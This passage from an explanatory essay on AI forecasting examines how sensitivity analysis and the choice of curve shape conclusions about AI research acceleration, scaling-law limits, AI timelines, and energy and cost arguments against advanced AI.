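The capability condition looks much safer when inputs change one at a time. Moving any one input to the unfavourable end of its range leaves the capability returns at 1.35 or higher. When Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times, the condition failed in about 15% of the draws. With the other inputs at their baseline values, neither a low tail index nor a low elasticity makes the condition fail on its own, but together they reduce the returns to about 0.5.

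The shapes of the distributions also matter. The simulation's median for capability returns is 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, mainly because the baseline values of the tail index and the elasticity are near the favourable ends of their ranges, while the simulation draws evenly from across each range.

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. The efficiency condition holds in 56% and the capability condition in 85%, so checking only one would make acceleration look more likely. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. This comparison does not depend on whether either ratio is above one.

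Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in the yes/no answer, and learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs, so the total index of efficiency progress is 76%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress meet both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

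The index of zero for time-horizon growth leaves out the uncertainty about which period is the better guide. The input's range covers only the statistical error in the trend since 2023, over which the time horizon doubled every 131 days. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled every 196 days, a rate of about 1.3 a year, which is below the bottom of the range. The slower rate by itself would leave the returns at about 2.3, so the capability condition would still hold, but it would fail in more of the draws.

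Tadepalli pooled four estimates of the rate of efficiency progress: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. He averaged them, giving half the weight to the first because only it measures the efficiency of running a model. He also averaged their reported uncertainties. This leaves out the disagreement between the estimates, and the resulting distribution gives almost no probability to a rate as low as 0.09. The omission has little effect on the chance of meeting the efficiency condition, which is 56% in the paper and 57% in a rough calculation that draws from one estimate at a time, in proportion to its weight. In that calculation, draws from the lowest estimate nearly always fail, but that estimate no longer reduces the rates drawn from the other three.

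He drew the inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. This suggests that their measurement errors are independent, but the quantities themselves may still be related. Software's share of time-horizon growth is calculated from a rate of algorithmic progress, so faster algorithmic progress would probably raise both this share and efficiency progress. The two conditions would then hold or fail together more often. The change would probably be modest, since software's share has a first-order index of only 1%.

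The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns against reading it as the probability that AI research will accelerate itself. It is also not the chance that enough compute will exist to train a particular system, because the paper does not estimate a training requirement. The model includes compute only as the inference compute that runs AI researchers.

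The model also omits the compute used for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. In the model, AI never takes over all research tasks, and better-than-human judgement about what to research counts only as an efficiency gain. Some of the data cover different periods, with staff growth measured mainly since late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covering April 2024 to November 2025. No direct estimate of the substitution elasticity exists, so its range comes from related quantities in economics and AI research. The Sobol indices cannot be used to measure how much any of these omissions matters, because they divide up only the uncertainty that the analyst put into the model.

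## Testing whether the conclusion depends on the assumed curve

The methods described so far vary the numbers in an equation but not its form, so they can't reveal that the form is wrong. If an analyst assumes that a trend is a straight line and draws its slope at random 100,000 times, every draw will be a straight line, even if the true trend bends. Uncertainty about the form of the equations is called structural uncertainty.

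The choice of curve matters most when a claim extrapolates far beyond the data. Two curves can be almost indistinguishable over the measured range and still differ by many orders of magnitude at the point being estimated.

### How fast error falls with compute

Claims that a scaling path will run out usually start from a power law. Researchers train models of increasing size and find that

error ∝ compute^(−a)

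where a is the scaling exponent. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, which is about 1,000 times at a = 0.10 and a million times at a = 0.05. Small differences in a matter a great deal, because halving it squares the factor.

The calculation makes four assumptions, each of which can fail separately: the same exponent holds all the way to the target, more compute could bring the error to zero, methods stay the same, and the error is a good measure of what people want from the system.

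### Image recognition, projected in 2020

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected 1,058 papers to see how progress on standard tests had depended on compute. On ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, the error rate had fallen roughly in proportion to compute^(−0.11), so compute had risen as about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 7 to 13.9. In theory, compute rising as the fourth power could be enough. They concluded that deep learning could not reach several targets on current trends and would need fundamental redesign.

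They projected the cost of these targets with two curves that fitted the data about equally well. One assumes that compute grows polynomially with performance, and the other that it grows exponentially. The best ImageNet error at the time was 11.5%, which took about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million to reach.

| ImageNet error | Polynomial curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^28 FLOP, $10^11 | 10^36 FLOP, $10^19 |
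| 1% | 10^37 FLOP, $10^20 | 10^129 FLOP, $10^112 |

Kurzweil speculated that the whole universe could perform at most 10^90 calculations per second. At that rate, the largest of these runs would take 10^39 seconds. This result reflects the assumed curve more than the compute that image recognition needs.

Varying the exponent does not show how much the estimate depends on the choice of curve. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, which multiplies the compute by 340 if the exponent is 7 and by 107,000 if it is 13.9, a spread of 2.5 orders of magnitude. Changing from the polynomial to the exponential curve adds 8 orders of magnitude. For the 1% target, the spread from the exponent is about 7 orders of magnitude, and the gap between the curves is 92.

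The estimated power also depends on how compute is measured. When Thompson and colleagues estimated compute from the hardware each team had used, the power for ImageNet rose from 9 to about 14. The table's 100,000-fold increase for the 5% target is consistent with the higher power, while the ninth power would give about 1,800-fold. For three other tests, including one of finding names in text, the power was around 50. In those fields hardware use had grown a lot but results had improved little, so the curve is extrapolated a long way from a small change in error.

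Better methods would lower all of these requirements. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of algorithmic progress were worth a tenfold increase in compute, which implies 100-fold over six years. Epoch AI's rate of 2.5x a year for image recognition gives about 240-fold over the same period. With either gain, the polynomial requirement for 5% error falls to 10^26 FLOP or less, below the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. The exponential requirement is still about seven orders of magnitude above Grok 4's training compute. So whether today's largest training runs could reach the target depends on the curve, and hardly at all on which of these two rates is used. Thompson and colleagues warned that algorithmic progress may help less at the cutting edge than behind it. They also offered the projected sums as a measure of how much efficiency would have to improve, and didn't expect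 anyone to spend them.

Neither curve includes an error floor. If some of the test photographs are mislabelled or ambiguous, some error will remain however much compute a developer uses, and a 1% target might be unreachable.

### The case for a wall in language models

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that scaling up language models can't make them reliable enough for science with a practical amount of resources. They use exponents published in 2020 by OpenAI researchers, who measured how the loss, the error in predicting text, fell with more parameters (0.075), data (0.095) and compute (0.05). Coveney and Succi round up to 0.1, which they call generous, and calculate that a tenfold cut in error takes 10^10 times the resources. With the exponent for compute, it takes 10^20 times. Monte Carlo methods in physics have an exponent of 0.5, so the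 same cut takes only 100 times as much computation, which physicists already consider demanding.

They accept that there is no wall in the strict sense, since the loss still falls as models grow, but they claim that reducing it much further would take too much compute. If a single tenfold cut in error really did need 10^20 times today's compute, they would probably be right. Forethought's estimates of how far software, chip efficiency and energy supply could ever improve add up to 20 to 27 orders of magnitude, and that cut would use up most or all of them.

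The argument treats the whole loss as error that a better model could remove. But even a perfect model would have some loss, because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. Researchers call this remainder the irreducible error, and the part above it the reducible error. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, find that leaving out this floor on the loss can make the exponent look less than half as large as it is. In their experiments with small networks trained on language and on simplified versions of it, the exponent for data was about 0.5, the same as for Monte Carlo methods. However, they fitted a separate floor for each model size, so the 0.5 describes how quickly more data brings a model of fixed size to its own limit, which a larger model could go beyond.

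### The reply about the floor

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answer critics who had raised this objection. They call the floor a pedestal and write the total loss, as a share of its starting value, as

L = p + (1 − p) × N^(−α)

where N is the size of the model or dataset and p is the height of the pedestal. They then calculate a running exponent, the rate at which the total loss is falling at a given size:

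running exponent = α × (1 − p) × N^(−α) / L

With α = 1/3 and a pedestal, or floor, of 10%, the running exponent is 0.16 after a 1,000-fold increase in size and 0.03 after a millionfold increase. Succi and colleagues conclude that even if the underlying exponent is 1/3, large models behave as though it were 0.1 or less, so the floor doesn't make scaling viable.

The arithmetic is right, but the running exponent is a poor measure of whether scaling has become unaffordable. In this example, a millionfold increase in size removes 99% of the reducible error, and the total loss then falls slowly because little is left to remove. Halving the remaining reducible error still takes only an eightfold increase in size, as it did at the beginning.

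They also argue that a pedestal is a defect, because a sound numerical method should approach the exact answer as it uses more resources. That standard is reasonable for an equation with one solution but harder to apply to predicting text. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), every task in which a model generates an answer has a reliability ceiling that no model can exceed. Part of the shortfall comes from ambiguity in the task. The rest comes from missing context, so more information could reduce it but more training compute could not.

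### A published fit with intervals fifty times too narrow

The best-known curve with a floor comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

This is the earlier equation for the loss without its two factors for better methods, and E is the floor. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart, and refitted the equation.

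| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fit had very narrow intervals. Its interval for how fast the best model size grows with compute ran from 0.454 to 0.455. The refit's 80% interval for the same quantity is about 0.05 wide, or about 50 times as wide. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required around 600,000 training runs.

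A lead author of the original study later traced the problem to the fitting program, which had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. This made the errors so small that the program stopped before it found the best values. The team had estimated its uncertainty by repeating the fit on random resamples of the data. Those fits stopped early too, so the answers barely moved from their starting points and looked very precise. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

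The practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter still holds. Two other methods in the original study had pointed to that ratio, the team used it to train Chinchilla, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that it holds up under a range of perturbations. But a forecaster who extends the curve also needs the floor and the exponents. At Chinchilla's size, the original fit gives a reducible loss of 0.23 and the refit gives 0.16, even though both use the same equation and the same experiments.

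### What the refit does to the wall

Coveney and Succi's calculation can be repeated with the refitted curve. If a developer divides compute between parameters and data to minimize loss, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or −0.18.

| Curve | Compute to halve the error | Compute to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, no floor, exponent 0.05 | 1 million times | 10^20 times |
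| Total loss, no floor, exponent 0.10 | 1,000 times | 10^10 times |
| Reducible loss in the refit | 49 times | 400,000 times |
| Total loss in the refit | Impossible | Impossible |

The halving in the last row is impossible with any amount of compute because Chinchilla's total loss is 1.97 and the floor is 1.82. Depending on the curve and on which error the claimant means, halving the error takes 49 times the compute, takes a million times the compute, or is impossible. The statistical uncertainty in the refit matters far less. If the errors in α and β are independent, the 90% interval for the factor of 49 runs from about 38 to 64.

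Cutting Chinchilla's reducible loss tenfold would take about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is less than twice the compute in the earlier hardware estimates for a $200 billion cluster running for 100 days in 2030. The largest models in the fit had only about 16 billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation and I would not be surprised by a large error.

Succi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect small exponents. In a theory by Sharma and Kaplan, the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. Any dataset with more than 40 such coordinates would have an exponent below 0.1, and they put language models at around 100, which implies 0.04. But the derivation starts from the gap between a function and its approximation, which shrinks to zero as the model grows, so the predicted exponent should be compared with the one for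 reducible error. Both exponents in the refit are about 0.35, which would correspond to 11 coordinates. Either the count of 100 is too high or the formula doesn't describe these models well, so the theory only weakly supports exponents of 0.05 to 0.1.

### When a curve flattens

Even when a curve has visibly stopped falling, its shape doesn't show why. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists several possible causes, including a temporary shortage of data, a problem with the training procedure, abilities that emerge only later, and patterns that the model's design cannot represent. These can look the same over a short range, but experiments can help to tell them apart. If longer training restores the old slope, the obstacle was temporary. If a differently designed model does better on the same data, the old design was the limit. If several good designs all settle at the same level, an irreducible floor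 becomes more plausible.

A change of design can also alter the exponent, rather than just reduce the compute by a constant factor. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute.

### From error to useful ability

Coveney and Succi acknowledge that the loss is only a "pseudo-metric", because lowering it further doesn't necessarily give better answers. A small fall in the loss may also bring a large gain in ability, which is just as important a problem. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that overall performance improves predictably with scale, but specific capabilities are often very hard to predict.

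Growth in the time horizon shows that the exponent of the loss is a bad guide to how fast ability grows. The time horizon has grown about 6.9x a year since 2023. If effective compute grew 10x to 30x a year over the same period, each doubling of the time horizon took only 2.3 to 3.4 times as much effective compute. With an exponent of 0.1, a doubling would have taken 1,000 times as much. This comparison is rough, because the time horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, far below the reliability that Coveney and Succi have in mind. Developers also changed their methods during those years, notably by adding reinforcement learning.

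Coveney and Succi think it very unlikely that systems that reason step by step or act as agents will scale sustainably, since they are built from the same language models. They are more hopeful about systems in which a language model proposes ideas and another component checks them. The error rate of such a system need not follow the power law. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time, its attempts are independent, and the checker never makes a mistake. The chance that ten attempts all fail is about 0.1%, so ten times the inference compute has cut the failure rate about 500-fold. In practice, attempts share errors and checkers make mistakes, so the gain will be smaller, and there may be none in fields where answers are hard to check. Even so, a curve for the error of a single unchecked answer does not describe this kind of system.

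### A parameter that bends the curve

Forecasting models contain assumed curves too, sometimes as a single parameter. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, has 33 parameters. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. To estimate when one will arrive, the model extends the trend in time horizons to the length of task it would have to handle. The model then adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, and for AI's own contribution to research.

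The model also has a parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential if each takes less time than the one before. The next table uses invented numbers, with a first doubling that takes four months.

| Doublings needed | Each 10% shorter | All equal | Each 10% longer |
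|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 months | 20 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
| 20 | 35 months | 80 months | 229 months |

After five doublings the curves are only a few months apart, so noisy data could fit any of them. After twenty, the dates range from about 3 to 19 years away. On the superexponential curve, task length reaches infinity after 40 months, whatever length the forecaster requires. The choice of curve also determines how much the other inputs matter. Raising the requirement from 10 doublings to 20 makes the tasks 1,000 times as long, but adds just nine months on the superexponential curve, compared with almost 14 years on the curve where each doubling takes longer than the last.

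AI Futures Project prefers the superexponential curve on theoretical grounds. A system that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such systems are possible, the trend must eventually steepen. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that the steepening has begun or will begin before the automated coder arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that switching to an exponential curve with his other inputs unchanged moved his forecast for the automated coder five years later, to 2034. The exponential curve gave 2030 when he used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months.

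### Errors in the earlier AI 2027 models

The project's earlier models, published in April 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027*, show how structural errors can survive ordinary testing. With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, one of those models gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone. The new model gives December 2031. By AI Futures Project's own account, the five years break down roughly as follows:

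- two years because partly automated research speeds up progress less than before
- one year from adding the compute used for experiments
- one year from slower projected growth in compute and staff
- one year from other changes to the inputs

The first two changes are to the equations. In the old model, the forecasters had unknowingly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder as it goes on. The model also had a bug in how it filled in the speed-up between present systems and the superhuman coder. Random sampling within the old model would not have found either problem. Switching the model from superexponential to exponential growth moved the forecast date only to September 2028, so even a test of its most contested assumption would have missed most of the later revision.

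Lifland adjusts the result by hand to allow for errors of this kind. When the old model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, he put his own median at 2030, which he now thinks looks better. He moves the new model's median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes and possible data shortages, and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The size of such an adjustment is a guess, but leaving it out means assuming that the equations are right.

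### A forecast with eight parameters

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simpler alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He objected that the AI Futures Model is too sensitive to the parameter that bends the time-horizon curve, which on its own could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle the value of that parameter, so his model leaves it out and uses algorithmic progress directly. It has eight parameters and two main equations:

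dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is compute, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so there are twice as many people on each when f is 50%, and 100 times as many when f is 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much research gains from labour and compute, and β sets how quickly software becomes harder to improve.

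In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, E is the amount of it at which AI can do half of the tasks, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The parameter v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2 for 1/v means that going from 50% to 99% of tasks automated takes 3.0 to 8.4 orders of magnitude more effective compute.

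He assumed that software efficiency was growing 5x a year in January 2026 and that AI could already do 25% to 50% of the tasks. He also assumed that compute would grow 2.6x a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. He calls these values educated guesses. When all the parameters are drawn at random, the median date for 99% automation is 2032.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis varied each parameter while drawing the others from their distributions. β and 1/v matter most, because software may become much harder to improve and automation may respond slowly to better models. The division of research between labour and compute has little effect because both are growing fast. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the date is 2034. Slow automation delays it beyond 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. Kwa therefore thinks a later date would require high values of both β and 1/v.

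This analysis can't show how much superexponential growth would change the forecast, because the equations exclude it. Kwa excluded it deliberately, to be conservative, and also assumed that progress on automated tasks can't make up for a lack of progress on the rest. The logistic curve also rules out full automation, because it approaches 100% without reaching it. The AI Futures Model can give a date for the full automation of coding because its corresponding curve levels off at 105% by default, but neither limit is based on evidence about the last few tasks.

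Kwa takes the similar dates as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. The similarity is some support, but METR's version began as a simplification of that model and approximates its projection of compute after 2030. The two models also date different milestones. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. People who doubt the forecast probably do so because they expect progress to stall, so the exception covers much of the disagreement. Kwa would like to test the model on the years before 2026 but thinks this is probably not feasible, since AI was automating very little research before 2025.

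### Comparing rival curves

With enough data, an analyst can compare curves directly. They can choose several forms that have some justification, such as a power law with and without a floor, or exponential and superexponential growth, then fit each one without the most recent or largest results and check how well it predicts those results. Holding out results at random is a weaker test, because most of them will lie between points used to fit the curve.

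A curve that closely matches the data it was fitted to may still extrapolate poorly. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla equation with a new one and with modified versions of both. On one set of training runs, modifying the new equation raised its R², the share of variation it explains, from 0.995 to 0.996 but almost quadrupled its error on the farthest extrapolation. On another set, modifying the Chinchilla equation left R² at 0.995 but cut the error on the farthest extrapolation by two thirds.

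An analyst can also fit a flexible curve instead of choosing a formula. Barkeshli and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the loss from model size and data, and it was more accurate than the Chinchilla equation on results withheld from training. This works well within the range of the experiments, but there is no particular reason to expect a flexible curve to stay accurate far outside it.

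Correctly predicting held-out data supports a curve only over a similar distance beyond the data used to fit it. AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted already. By that standard, a curve that correctly predicts one held-out order of magnitude gives little reason to trust its predictions ten orders of magnitude further out. If several curves pass the test, the analyst should keep them all and report how much the estimates vary between curves as well as within each one.

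| Question | Spread within one form | Spread between forms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for 5% error on ImageNet | 2.5 OOM | 8 OOM |
| Compute to halve a language model's error | 0.2 OOM | 4.3 OOM, or impossible |
| Date of the automated coder, with Kokotajlo's other inputs | 4 years | 5 years |

The first two figures in the middle column come from the intervals for the exponents. The third comes from comparing an exponential trend's longer-run and recent growth rates. For both compute questions, reporting only the uncertainty within one functional form would leave out most of the disagreement.

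An analyst can treat the form of the curve as one more input, give each form a probability, draw it at random along with the numerical inputs, and calculate a Sobol index for the choice of form. But the probabilities are judgements, and averaging can hide disagreement between the forms. If one form gives a factor of 49 and another gives "impossible", the two results have no meaningful average, and a reader needs to know which assumption causes the difference.

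## Three claims of impossibility, tested

Published arguments against advanced AI often rest on a hardware limit. Stiefel and Coggan's argument depends on the claim that advanced AI would use too much electricity, a calculation by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders on the claim that it would cost too much per hour, and an essay by Tim Dettmers on the claim that chips have stopped improving.

### An energy bill for superintelligence

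Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a system far more intelligent than people would need more electricity than any country can generate. They don't think such a system is impossible in principle. Their claim is about present semiconductor technology, and it comes from multiplying four factors:

power = brain power × relative inefficiency × group size × superiority

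A brain runs on 12 watts. Relative inefficiency is the energy a computer uses divided by the energy a brain uses for the same work, which the paper puts at 2.7 × 10^13. The group size is 8 billion, because the paper assumes a superintelligence would have to outdo humanity as a whole. Superiority is 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one.

12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W

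For one brain, the result is 9.7 × 10^14 W. The United States could generate 1.2 × 10^12 W in early 2022, so the estimate exceeds US capacity by 2.9 orders of magnitude for one brain and 12.8 for eight billion. Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to substitute their own values, but maintain that any reasonable set would put the power use orders of magnitude above that of a large industrial country.

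### Where the inefficiency factor comes from

The factor of 2.7 × 10^13 comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Stiefel and Coggan scale up its energy use in four steps:

- Simulating 10 million neurons of the mouse cortex takes 270 kilowatts.
- A whole mouse brain has 10 times as many neurons, so it would take 2.7 megawatts.
- A human brain has 1,000 times as many again, so it would take 2.7 gigawatts.
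- The computer needs more than eight hours to simulate one second, so keeping up with a real brain would take about 30,000 times as much power.

The result is 7.8 × 10^13 W, and dividing it by 12 W gives a factor of 6.5 × 10^12. Stiefel and Coggan's figure is four times as high because they give the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts as 9 × 10^8 instead of 2.25 × 10^8. Correcting this lowers the margin by only 0.6 OOM. One brain would still need about 190 times the generating capacity of the United States.

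The factor also combines the amount of computation the simulation performs with the energy the computer uses per operation, and an analyst should separate the two. By the paper's figures, the simulation would need 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s to run a human brain in real time, and the computer delivered 5.4 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when Stiefel and Coggan wrote, delivered 15 times as many FLOP per joule.

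The figure of 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s is more than a million times the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain. It is also about 60 times the number of bits per second that a conventional computer could erase on the brain's 20 watts, even with perfectly efficient chips. The simulation therefore seems to do far more arithmetic than the brain's work requires.

### A lower bound on the wrong quantity

Stiefel and Coggan stress that their estimate is a lower bound. The simulation leaves out many processes inside and between cells, such as changes in the strength of synapses, and some of the brain's 12 watts go to maintaining tissue. These are good reasons to think that a complete simulation would use more energy. But the relevant term in the equation is the least energy that any equally intelligent machine could use, and the energy used by one laborious method can't establish that minimum. A complete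 simulation that behaved like a brain would give an upper bound on it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats even the brain's own computation as an upper bound, and concludes that a gaming graphics card would probably be enough for human-level AI at human speed.

Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain, but argue that it would still have to do the same amount of computation. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work over a given distance whether a car or an ox does it. However, the cart's weight and friction determine that work, whereas two programs can reach the same answer with very different numbers of operations. Stiefel and Coggan reject such shortcuts because they think clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable enough to be truly intelligent. Even if they are right, a machine would only have to match the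 brain's computation, and simulating the brain's cells and molecules may take far more computation than that.

They also allow that a machine without the biological detail might be 1,000 times as efficient as the simulation, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it. For one brain, it would solve the problem, because the power would fall from 9.7 × 10^14 to 9.7 × 10^11 W, about 80% of US capacity, or a fifth with the corrected factor. The claim about "any reasonable set of assumptions" therefore fails under an assumption that Stiefel and Coggan suggest themselves.

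### The same equation with other inputs

With the computation and the efficiency separated, the equation becomes

power = FLOP/s per brain × group size × 3 / FLOP per joule

A current AI chip delivers roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* cites an estimate that 32 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, each with a peak speed of 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, draw 24 to 27 kilowatts. That is about 0.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, and the largest known data centre gave 1.5 × 10^12. The table uses 10^12, and its last row runs the mouse simulation's computation on current chips. US capacity is 1.2 terawatts (TW).

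| FLOP/s per brain | One brain | One million | Eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 30 W | 30 MW | 0.24 TW |
| 10^15 | 3 kW | 3 GW | 24 TW |
| 10^17 | 300 kW | 300 GW | 2,400 TW |
| 4.2 × 10^23 (simulation) | 1.3 TW | 1.3 × 10^6 TW | 10^10 TW |

For one brain, the verdict is reversed throughout Carlsmith's range. At his central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, the machine draws about as much power as an electric kettle. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, its author independently estimates about 1 kilowatt per brain-sized system on graphics chips, which matches the table's figure before the multiplication by 3.

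For eight billion brains, the result runs from a fifth of US capacity to 2,000 times that capacity. The break-even values show what would settle it:

| Group size | Break-even FLOP/s per brain | Break-even FLOP per joule, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 × 10^23 | 2,500 |
| One million | 4 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^9 |
| Eight billion | 5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 |

Eight billion brains fit within US capacity if each needs less than 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is inside Carlsmith's range but well below its centre. If each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, chips have to become 20 times as efficient, which takes nine years if efficiency improves by 40% a year. If each needs 10^17 FLOP/s, chips have to become 2,000 times as efficient. Epoch AI thinks present chip technology allows a 200-fold improvement, which would be enough for 10^15 FLOP/s but not for 10^17.

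All these figures assume that chips run at their peak speed. If they sustain less than 20% of it, even the most favourable case for eight billion brains exceeds US capacity. If the brain's computation is drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and efficiency likewise from 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP per joule, eight billion brains fit within US capacity in about 18% of draws. Uncertainty about the brain's computation accounts for 80% of the variance in the logarithm of the power. The uniform distributions are assumptions, so the 18% only illustrates how uncertain the answer is.

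A realistic budget would be smaller, because no country will give all its electricity to one machine. With the 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects AI data centres to have by 2030, the break-even for eight billion brains falls to 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is below Carlsmith's range, so Stiefel and Coggan's claim of impossibility holds as long as chips stay at today's efficiency. For one brain, the claim fails by at least five orders of magnitude.

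The number of humans the system is meant to replace changes the result by almost ten orders of magnitude, but that number is a choice, so it can't be settled by better measurements. Stiefel and Coggan define a superintelligence as any artificial system significantly more intelligent than humans, which doesn't require it to replace all eight billion of them. They also acknowledge that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, but then multiply by the full population. The equation covers only the electricity for running a system, not for training it.

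### Sandberg's reply to an earlier energy argument

The physicist Lawrence Krauss had made a similar argument. He claimed that a computer as capable as a human mind would need more than 10 TW of power, a trillion times what a brain uses. If efficiency doubled every three years, closing that gap would take 40 doublings, or about 120 years.

In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg works backwards from Krauss's 10 TW. The average computer then in use spent about 25 nanojoules per operation, so that figure implied 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. Sandberg objects that assuming a number of operations for the brain and converting it into energy "will give you any answer you want". He also puts the doubling time at 1.57 years, which would shorten the wait to 63 years. Current chips perform 10^12 FLOP per joule, so they would need 400 megawatts to run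 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 1/25,000 of the power Krauss claimed, even if his implied figure for the brain is right.

Sandberg mainly argues that a machine and a person need not use the same energy for the same task. A simpler model of a neuron can reproduce its behaviour with 13 FLOP per millisecond instead of 1,200, a saving of about two orders of magnitude. Special-purpose hardware can save one or two more. The remaining saving depends on how directly a system does the task. For example, a person needs about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items because the brain does it through slow, general-purpose thinking, while a computer sorts the list in its memory almost at once.

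The first two savings total three or four orders of magnitude, enough to reverse Stiefel and Coggan's result for one brain even if the simulation is the starting point. An analyst who has already switched to AI chips should not count the saving from special-purpose hardware again.

Sandberg's calculations also show how much depends on what counts as computation. If each synapse performs as much computation as a detailed neuron model, the brain is within a factor of 17 of his figure for the thermodynamic limit. If the brain loses one bit of information per spike, as one simple model suggests, it is 11 orders of magnitude away. He concludes that the brain proves only that systems this efficient can exist, and that far more efficient ones may be possible.

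### Ten steps to less than 1%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, but the contest defined it more strictly as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call AI that meets the contest's definition transformative AGI. They divide the path to it into ten steps and give each a probability conditional on the steps before it. The last column shows what the overall probability would be if that row's step were certain and the others stayed the same.

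| Step | Probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 0.67% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 2.5% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots | 60% | 0.67% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 0.87% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.57% |
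| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.44% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.57% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.44% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.42% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.40%. Only the cost step can lift the total above 1% by itself, and its probability would have to rise from 16% to 40%. Reaching 10% takes much more, since the total would be about 14% even if the cost, learning and production steps were all certain. If all ten steps had the same probability, each would need to be 79% to reach 10%, compared with 58% for the published result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

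### The cost step

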